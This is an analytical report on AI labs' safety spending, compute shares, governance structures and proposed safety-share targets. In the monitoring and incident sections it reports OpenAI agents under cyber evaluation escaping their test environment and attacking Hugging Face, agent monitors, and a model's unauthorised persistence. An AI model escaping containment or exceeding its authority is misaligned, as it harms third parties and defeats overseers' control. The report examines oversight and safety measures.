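The most direct figure for compute is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026. The company published it in September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic thinks compute is worth tracking partly because it is among the easiest parts of AI research to verify.

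The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate, though the company plans to embed independent evaluators to monitor measures like this one. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down, so the 6% describes what it was doing in July and isn't a recommendation.

One week is a short sample because a lab's compute use rises and falls with its training runs. Suppose safety work uses a steady 6 units of compute. In a week when all other research uses 54 units, safety's share is 10%. When a large training run raises other research to 144 units, safety's share falls to 4%.

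Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and the company's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If research compute grew as fast as the rest, Anthropic was spending around $16 billion a year on it by July 2026, and the 6% for safety was about $1 billion a year. By this rough calculation, Anthropic probably spends more on compute for safety than most companies spend on research of any kind.

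The compute share (6%) is a fraction of research compute only, while the four-lab headcount share (3.4%) is a fraction of all staff, including salespeople. The compute share can therefore be higher even though safety research usually needs less compute than training does. At the invented lab, safety researchers are 3% of all staff and 10% of research staff. If they used 6% of research compute, they would be using less compute per person than the average researcher.

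Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, which has two possible readings. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research and development compute that went to AI-driven research, in which case it isn't a safety share. It could also be safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research, which would be double safety's 6% share of Anthropic's research compute overall. The evidence for the second reading is too weak to rely on, so the 6% is the figure to use.

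### What counts as safety compute

Some training makes a model both safer and more useful, so the safety share a lab reports depends on how the lab classifies that training. Suppose a lab spends 4% of its research compute on experiments that are clearly about safety, and another 8% on training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The lab could report 4% if it counts none of that training as safety, 8% if it counts half, or 12% if it counts all of it. Anthropic's 6% figure depends on a similar choice.

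Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a rule for what counts as capabilities work. They want to limit the compute that goes into it, and they expect companies to reframe their projects to avoid the limit. The simplest rule that an AI company couldn't get around would count everything it does as capabilities work. They prefer to exempt some narrow kinds of safety work and product development, so that a company subject to the limit can still use its spare compute to make models safer.

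Their rule tends to classify doubtful work as capabilities, because they think misclassifying a safety project does less harm than letting a capabilities project escape the limit. In the example above, the lab would probably have to report close to 4%. A lab that writes its own definition has the opposite incentive, so its self-reported share could be well above the one an auditor would calculate.

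Anthropic's 6% presumably leaves out most of the cost of safeguards such as the classifiers that screen customers' conversations, because these run on compute for serving customers. Developing and training a classifier is research, however, so that part could count toward the 6%.

Anthropic also runs monitors on its own AI agents, many of which do research. One monitor checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by agents and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Monitoring like this is safety work that can run on research compute, so safety's share could change considerably depending on whether a lab counts it.

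Many safety staff use almost no compute. At the hypothetical lab, the safeguards, security, risk and audit groups have 370 of the 580 safety staff. If the lab doubled all four groups, the share of its research compute that goes to safety would barely change.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all of humanity. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Soon afterwards, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six sources familiar with the team's work and reported that it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

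The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, when it was about to acquire far more. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

The table shows what share of OpenAI's current compute the first two readings would have meant, assuming its total compute grew fourfold each year, as Anthropic's compute spending has.

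| Year of the pledge | Total compute (first year = 1) | Team's share if it got 20% of the 2023 amount each year | Team's share if it got 5% of the 2023 amount each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 4 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Third | 16 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Fourth | 64 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

On the more generous of these readings, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving the team less than 1% of its compute by the end.

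Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team had to compete for compute like any other team, drawing on a general budget that OpenAI's leaders reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely refused. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

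The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had existed from the beginning. All spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

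According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing resources, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips do fewer calculations, so if the percentage refers to chips, the team's share of computation was even smaller. The article drew partly on notes by Amodei, who now runs a competitor, but he left OpenAI in 2020 and so can't have recorded the team's compute. The two reports agree on the shortfall, though they may share some sources.

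A share of 1% or 2% in the first three years would also have been consistent with a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth, so OpenAI might have argued in early 2024 that it was still on course. After it closed the team, it could keep the promise only by giving the compute to safety work elsewhere in the company.

That August, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as the promise it had made the previous July. But the earlier promise was about controlling AI systems smarter than people, while the new one covers any work OpenAI calls safety, which could include refusal training and content filters it would have built anyway. The new wording also doesn't tie the 20% to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so it could be the larger commitment if OpenAI applies it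 to current compute and defines safety strictly.

A small percentage of a large lab's compute can still be a lot per person. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. With 1% to 2% of that, a team of 25 would have $50 million to $100 million, or $2 million to $4 million per person. Most academic researchers have less than this, but the team had to test methods on the largest models, where a single experiment can be very expensive. These figures are rough because the team existed for only part of that year and the New Yorker's percentage may refer to a different total.

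### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work, a figure unrelated to the 20% pledge. OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

The overhead is the compute used for monitoring divided by the compute used for the work being monitored. At 20% overhead, a job that uses 100 units of compute needs another 20 for monitoring, which is 16.7% of the 120-unit total. Monitoring's share of the whole lab's compute depends on how much of the lab's work is monitored.

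| Share of other compute that the monitoring covers | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

If monitoring at Anthropic had the same overhead and covered half of the company's research compute, it alone would take 9.1%, more than the 6% Anthropic reported for all safety work. Anthropic's monitoring must therefore have a lower overhead, cover less of the research, or fall at least partly outside what the company counts as safety.

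Monitoring automatically uses more compute as the work it covers grows, but a safety research team has to ask for more each time the lab expands. A lab could therefore report a steady safety share of compute for years while monitoring took up more of it and left less for research on new safety methods.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tested them by attacking them. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and for a company racing its competitors, the delay may well have been a bigger sacrifice than the monitoring. The delay wouldn't appear in any safety share, because staff and chips that do capabilities work for the other fifty weeks still count as capabilities resources.

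Two events led to the pause, according to Constantin. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In early August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Like the oil companies that hired compliance staff after *Deepwater Horizon*, OpenAI raised its spending in response to an accident, but it also acted on its own test results.

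### Published research and job advertisements

Outsiders can count a lab's papers without the lab's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies labs' publications by topic. It starts from the belief, common among people who follow the industry, that Anthropic puts a larger share of its resources into making AI go well than Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Its author, who thinks the share should be very high, published the code so that others can check the analysis. The author also warns that although the analysis measures the safety share of publications accurately, the link between that share and the real question is doubtful.

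A project at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, made a broader count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or 12.5%, were about safety and reliability. This isn't the labs' share, because the papers came from six American universities as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The count also includes reliability work that a safety department might never do.

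The council's count is more useful for showing what the companies study. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly focused on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and testing before release, while problems that appear after release, such as bias, received less attention. BP did plenty of safety work at its Texas City refinery, but on the wrong hazards. A breakdown by topic might reveal that kind of mistake, which safety's total share can't.

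Counting papers probably makes labs look more focused on safety than they are, and this bias may be growing. Labs have good commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and to publish safety research, which improves their reputation and helps them recruit. If a lab has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes 8 papers from the first group and 20 from the second, safety makes up 10% of its projects but 29% of its papers. If competition then leads the lab to publish only 10 of the capabilities papers, safety's share of papers rises to 44%, though nobody has changed what they work on.

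Paper counts also don't measure effort, since a short paper by one person counts as much as a project that took twenty people a year.

Labs advertise capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs, so job advertisements can be used to compare the two. However, they measure hiring rather than size. If the invented lab had 600 openings and 40 were in its safety function, safety would be 6.7% of openings, compared with 11.6% of current staff. The lab might be letting safety's share fall, or it might only be opening a sales office or have fewer departing safety staff to replace. One advertisement can also stand for several jobs, and labs fill some jobs without advertising them.

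### Comparing the labs

| Measure | Share | Of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff at four labs | 3.4% | All staff | March 2026 | Olson, through Mentat |
| Safety compute at Anthropic | About 6% | Research and development compute | One week in July 2026 | EconoTimes, from Anthropic's estimate |
| Compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team | 1–2% | OpenAI's compute | 2023–24 | The New Yorker, through Tech Brew |
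| OpenAI's monitoring | 16.7% | Compute for the monitored work and its monitoring | August 2026 | Calculated from Constantin |
| Papers on safety and reliability | 12.5% | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities | 2020–25 | Strauss and colleagues |

In this table, the 6% for Anthropic covers all its safety work, while the 1% to 2% for OpenAI covers a single team two years earlier. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic does three to six times as much for safety as OpenAI. Only Olson's estimate and the count of papers apply a single measure to several labs. Olson's measure is the least clearly defined, and the count of papers mixes the labs' work with that of universities.

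The evidence is thinner for other developers. Olson's figure for xAI is two or three people, and the evidence for Google DeepMind consists of growth rates and part of Olson's remaining 170. Meta appears only in the count of papers, which combines it with ten other organisations. Epoch AI's cost breakdown for the Chinese companies Minimax and Z.ai separates compute from other spending, but not safety from capabilities. A low or missing figure may reflect how little a company publishes rather than neglect of safety.

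None of these figures shows how much money a lab spends on safety in total. Company accounts usually separate research from the cost of serving customers, but they don't list safety spending separately. Labs do announce grants, such as the $10 million that OpenAI offered outside researchers in December 2023 for work on controlling advanced AI. That was about 0.2% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and development compute the following year.

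It's also hard to tell whether any lab's safety share is rising or falling. Kokotajlo's count follows one group of staff over time, but the group has only a few dozen people. Anthropic's 6% could start a useful series if the company repeats the measurement with the same definition. None of the figures comes with an outside audit. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for such audits of regular reports on compute.

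A lab could publish much better headcount figures with little effort. It can count from its payroll how many people work in safety research, evaluation, safeguards, security, risk and audit, and how many work in research altogether. Outsiders could then calculate every staff ratio given for the invented lab, and add or remove groups if they disagreed with the lab's definition of safety staff.

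## Who safety staff answer to at frontier AI developers

The labs publish more about who can stop a model than about how many people work on safety. OpenAI's rules are the most detailed, partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on some of them in 2025.

### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) that builds and sells OpenAI's models. The foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can block a release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

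Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement also calls for a contract that gives the committee the right to approve what the company does on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits. Kolter can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

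On paper, the committee has both independence and stop authority, but it may lack staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The agreement requires the company to provide whatever staff the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. Without such help, the committee mostly knows what the company's staff choose to show it.

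The two boards also have nearly the same members. In September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI hadn't named the second. It had added two directors in July, but they joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

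Executives make the safety decisions below board level. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and company leaders can approve or reject its advice.

For training runs, OpenAI published stricter guidelines in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The aim is for these to become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

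1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model, contains it and monitors it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. A research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Each of them can veto the run.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if a high-priority safety alert goes unacknowledged for too long. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Its *Control Room* describes the system for stopping runs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

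Three reviewers with vetoes are more likely to stop a dangerous run if they judge independently. Suppose each would spot and block such a run 40% of the time. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is 78%. If they all rely on the same evidence and want to please the same boss, that chance could be as low as 40%.

At OpenAI, all three may sit inside research. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) says that when the previous head of safety left in July 2026, the role was to pass to an executive in charge of both research and safety. Saachi Jain has since become head of safety. If Jain reports to that executive, the person with the safety veto depends on someone who also wants the training run to finish for pay and promotion. A bank under the US heightened standards couldn't arrange its risk function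 this way.

OpenAI also has two frameworks, and the older, stricter one probably has less legal force. OpenAI wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in 2026 to meet its duties in California and the EU, and California can fine the company for violating it. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer framework omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. The newer framework also applies mainly to released models, though the worst incident of 2026 happened during internal testing.

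OpenAI has a chief compliance officer, so it has part of a second line of defense. It promised California an Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors, but by September Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation of one. The training guidelines give auditors enough access to verify a safety case. Their work would count as internal audit if they report to the board, but as another management check if they report to research.

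### Anthropic

Anthropic assigns much of this work to a responsible scaling officer, a staff member who oversees its safety policy. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the company could go ahead with a model. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to push aside, but Kaplan wasn't independent of the scientific work he also led.

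Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company, are above them. The Trust can choose a majority of the directors, who could dismiss the chief executive, but it doesn't run the company or employ the safety staff. Its members choose their own successors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires risk reports and sets rules for outside review of them. The reports date from version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that they assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is how much danger Anthropic adds to what would exist anyway. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it.

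That puts the strongest check on the decisions where Anthropic has most reason to fool itself. A company in a race can nearly always argue that others will build the technology anyway. But the policy still allows Anthropic to proceed after publishing a report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable.

Anthropic has signed the EU code of practice, which commits it to separate roles for monitoring risk and for internal assurance. Neither its responsible scaling officer nor its outside reviewers fully serve as the third line, internal audit. The officer is part of management, and the reviewers check particular reports, whereas an internal audit team would choose what to examine.

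### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff decide whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. The 2025 versions of the company's Frontier Safety Framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as bodies that could review a dangerous capability and the plan for dealing with it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led the AGI Safety Council. A model that reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after the appropriate body had accepted the safety case.

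Google and DeepMind employ the members of these councils and can move them to other jobs. Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit committee outside that management chain. But its parent, Alphabet, has an internal audit department overseen by a board committee. Large public companies need such a department to check their accounts, and Alphabet's could also review safety cases if it hired auditors who understood them.

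Meta's 2025 framework left decisions about dangerous models to the company's senior leaders. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace any director, so nobody inside Meta can overrule him for long. Elon Musk has similar control at xAI. Either company could still build a strong second line of defense, but Zuckerberg or Musk could dismantle it.

### When labs stopped, and when they didn't

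Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company's board committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review. He said there had been no pushback. That could mean the company respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything very expensive.

A veto is useless if the person who holds it never gets to review the model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 about a bypassed safety review.

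OpenAI failed a harder test in July, when AI agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and other reports. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. It isn't public whether the board committee knew about the earlier warnings.

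This was partly a failure of detection, but people had also noticed something odd and chosen to carry on, much as managers did at Texas City. The automatic pause in the September guidelines might not have helped, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and here the responders had looked at the activity and judged it acceptable. The dissent report is probably the more relevant reform, because it requires someone to argue against continuing before the run proceeds.

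When OpenAI paused training after the attack, it also moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

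This is the best public evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can block a product, and it came after the company had merged safety with research. But the timing made blocking the product easier. OpenAI had been in the news for two months over agents that exceeded their authority, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing another model with the same fault might have hurt the company more than delaying it. A lab's safety staff will find it harder to block a release when the model is profitable, a rival has just released a better one, and nobody outside the lab knows about the problem.

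Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement shows that a chief executive can slow a lab down. Whether Anthropic's responsible scaling officer or its Long-Term Benefit Trust could do so against the chief executive's wishes remains untested.

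### Resignations and dismissals

David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. He argues in *The Atlantic* that AI firms aren't "nearly careful enough" and need the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His complaint is mainly about culture. He thinks OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

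If Robinson is right, another committee wouldn't help much, because someone who writes a safety report a week before launch can be fully independent and still have no time to find problems. Staff size also matters here, because more staff could work on several launches at once.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The two seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether to stay and work on it.

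Resignations are weak evidence about a lab's structure. People who are content rarely publish essays saying so, and someone may leave a well-run safety team because they think nobody should build the product.

Dismissals bear more directly on the independence of safety staff. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The following week they wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and argue that their contacts with outside groups were part of their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. The three warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outsiders.

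This account comes from people who had just lost their jobs, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. Whoever was right, some of the remaining safety staff will report less if they can't tell which conduct will get them fired. A lab could partly remedy this by giving whoever is investigating its latest incident the protection from removal that the Basel Committee wants for a bank's chief risk officer.

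### Separate teams or embedded ones

OpenAI has closed or broken up several safety teams. When it disbanded Superalignment in 2024, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In early 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public, and called the change routine reorganisation.

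The third case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated this report, then added the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks.

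Those who want separate safety teams worry, as Constantin did, that without them nobody will assess a model's risks together. A model might be acceptable on cyber risk and on autonomy when each is judged alone, but dangerous because it combines the two. A separate team also has its own budget, so outsiders can notice when it shrinks. BP's experience after it broke up Amoco's process safety group supports the case for separate teams.

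However, OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate, had a famous leader and was publicly promised compute, and it still didn't get the chips. Safety researchers embedded in model development work on the model every day, so they can change how the company trains it, and they are present when colleagues make decisions. A separate team may write papers that the product engineers never read.

Much of the disagreement over who safety staff should answer to goes away once their jobs are considered separately. Researchers who invent safer training methods are operating staff, and there is a good case for embedding them in research teams. Evaluators who decide whether those methods worked need some distance from that work. OpenAI's Preparedness team both assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Keeping the team together would have preserved its overview, but it would still have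 been checking its own work. A better arrangement might move the designers into research and leave a smaller group of evaluators outside it, reporting to the board.

### Ratings and outside evaluators

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the best-known rating of the labs, has a panel of experts grade companies in several areas. In its 2025 editions, the governance grade covered a company's legal structure and mandate, and how it treats whistleblowers. The 2025 risk governance ratings from SaferAI, a French nonprofit, are closer to the three lines model. They covered who makes decisions, who challenges them, who audits the controls and what the board oversees.

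Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. A lab can earn credit for a committee with a veto even if the committee has no staff and receives little information. Kolter's two delays are better evidence of his authority than the agreement that gave him the power to impose them, but they became public only because of a lawsuit.

Outside evaluators may get more access to AI developers. On September 12, 2026, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, but the pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak and colleagues had feared restrictions like these and had asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a reason to limit METR's access. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators.

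Such evaluators need independence as well as access. Gujarat's auditors could enter the factories that chose and paid them, but many still filed false reports. An evaluator whom the lab selects, and whose access it can end, has a similar reason to be lenient. Labs could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. They could also agree in advance to let evaluators publish their conclusions without the lab's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

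## Proposed targets for the safety share

Most proposals for making AI labs safer concern reviews, vetoes or outside evaluators, but a few include targets for the safety share, ranging from 5% to a third. These targets are percentages of different totals, so 25% under one proposal could be much harder for a lab to reach than a third under another.

### One third of research budgets

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed the best-known target in October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* called on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Those budgets don't include what a company spends on serving customers. Research on discrimination by AI systems could count as ethical use, which makes the target easier to reach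 than one for safety alone.

The 24 authors argued that companies were putting vast resources into capabilities and far less into safety, and that society needed to prepare for the largest risks well before they arrived. They also thought that making models more capable wouldn't by itself solve some of the problems. For example, a more capable model is better at exploiting weaknesses in its developers' tests. These are good reasons to spend more than labs did in 2023, but they would support a fifth or a half about as well as a third, and the paper contains no calculation for the one-third figure.

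Under the marginal rule, with a 10% chance of disaster and an effectiveness of k = 10, a third is the best safety share if the disaster would cost about 28 annual research budgets. With k = 50, the disaster would have to cost about 3.5 million annual research budgets.

If safety gets a third of the funding and capabilities work gets the rest, capabilities work gets twice as much. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as product development. Bengio and colleagues described a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which could sound like a call for equal funding. Neither their paper nor the technology news site VentureBeat's report on it mentions any author who had argued for parity.

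*Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The revision kept the one-third figure, still without a derivation, and added an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. It also suggested that governments could offer prizes or commit in advance to buying useful results.

At the invented lab, safety researchers, evaluators and their compute take up about 7% of the research budget. Hiring alone couldn't raise this to a third, because compute makes up more than four fifths of that budget. Even if all 1,500 research staff worked on safety, the share would be only about 22% unless the lab also moved compute. (This assumes that researchers earn the lab's average wage. Higher pay would raise the figure somewhat.)

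### Minimum shares of compute

Later proposals measure the safety share in compute instead of money. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government could require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. The aim is to slow the development of more capable models, which the group calls pacing, while companies keep earning revenue.

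This 25% is a share of all compute. Of the 30% that remains for research, safety would get 25 percentage points and capabilities 5, so safety would have 83% of research compute. Anthropic estimated its own share in July at 6%.

The group would start with a minimum of about 5% of all compute, low enough to be tolerable even if labs effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It recommends a pilot with a minimum of 5% to 20%. Anthropic may already be close to the bottom of that range. Its safety work gets 6% of research compute, which is about 4% of all compute if research takes two thirds of the total. But much of that work might not count toward the minimum, because the lab would have to publish the results and most of the code.

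The AI Futures Project gives the example of a government requiring labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety. Either minimum alone could slow progress if set high enough, but the group recommends using both to balance feasibility and safety. It doesn't explain why safety should get 25% of compute rather than 15%, with the other 10% going to customers.

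The timing has a clearer basis. The group is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile once AI can replace all of a lab's software engineers, because AI could then speed up its own development. Members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose such limits now, but all support an immediate pilot.

### A percentage from nuclear power

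The pseudonymous forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) also proposes 25% but explains the figure. According to the post, nuclear plants often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety, and 25% is the midpoint. The commitment would start at 25% when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and rise after that.

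The threshold of 205 seems to come from comparing the worst AI attack with the worst nuclear accident. ptd puts the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at $3 billion to $6 billion, and the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion. The strongest public model scored 169 at the time of the hack, and ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Going from 169 to 205 is about seven doublings, which raises the damage from a few billion dollars to roughly that of Chernobyl.

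ptd admits that this is heavily simplified, and the 25% doesn't follow from it. A nuclear plant's capital costs pay for physical equipment such as containment buildings and backup cooling, whose purpose engineers understand well. They offer little guidance on how much compute a lab should use to look for safety methods that don't exist yet.

ptd doesn't think 25% is enough either. The post presents it as something labs might actually agree to, which would set a precedent for stronger limits.

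### A cap on capabilities work, with audits

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities compute and checking the limit through regular public disclosures. It gives two examples of ways of dividing a lab's compute.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the lab trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
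| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The total for capabilities, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66% without pacing to 20% with it. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers and 7 to safety and other non-capabilities research. The scheme therefore slows capabilities work much more than it expands safety research.

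The division without pacing is consistent with Anthropic's IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion half-year compute bill. The division with pacing is only an illustration.

In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of very fast, AI-driven progress by a year. They think this probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

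The disclosures would work in four steps:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, what kind of chip it used and for how long.
2. AI systems and people classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and the lab converts time on different chips into a common unit.
3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities work.
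4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want labs to include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports, where a false statement would have more serious consequences.

The random sample would make large-scale relabelling hard to hide. Each project's chance of being chosen would be proportional to the compute it used. If 10% of the compute a lab reported as non-capabilities work had gone to capabilities, the sample of 30 projects would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% had, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from its description that the project was mislabelled.

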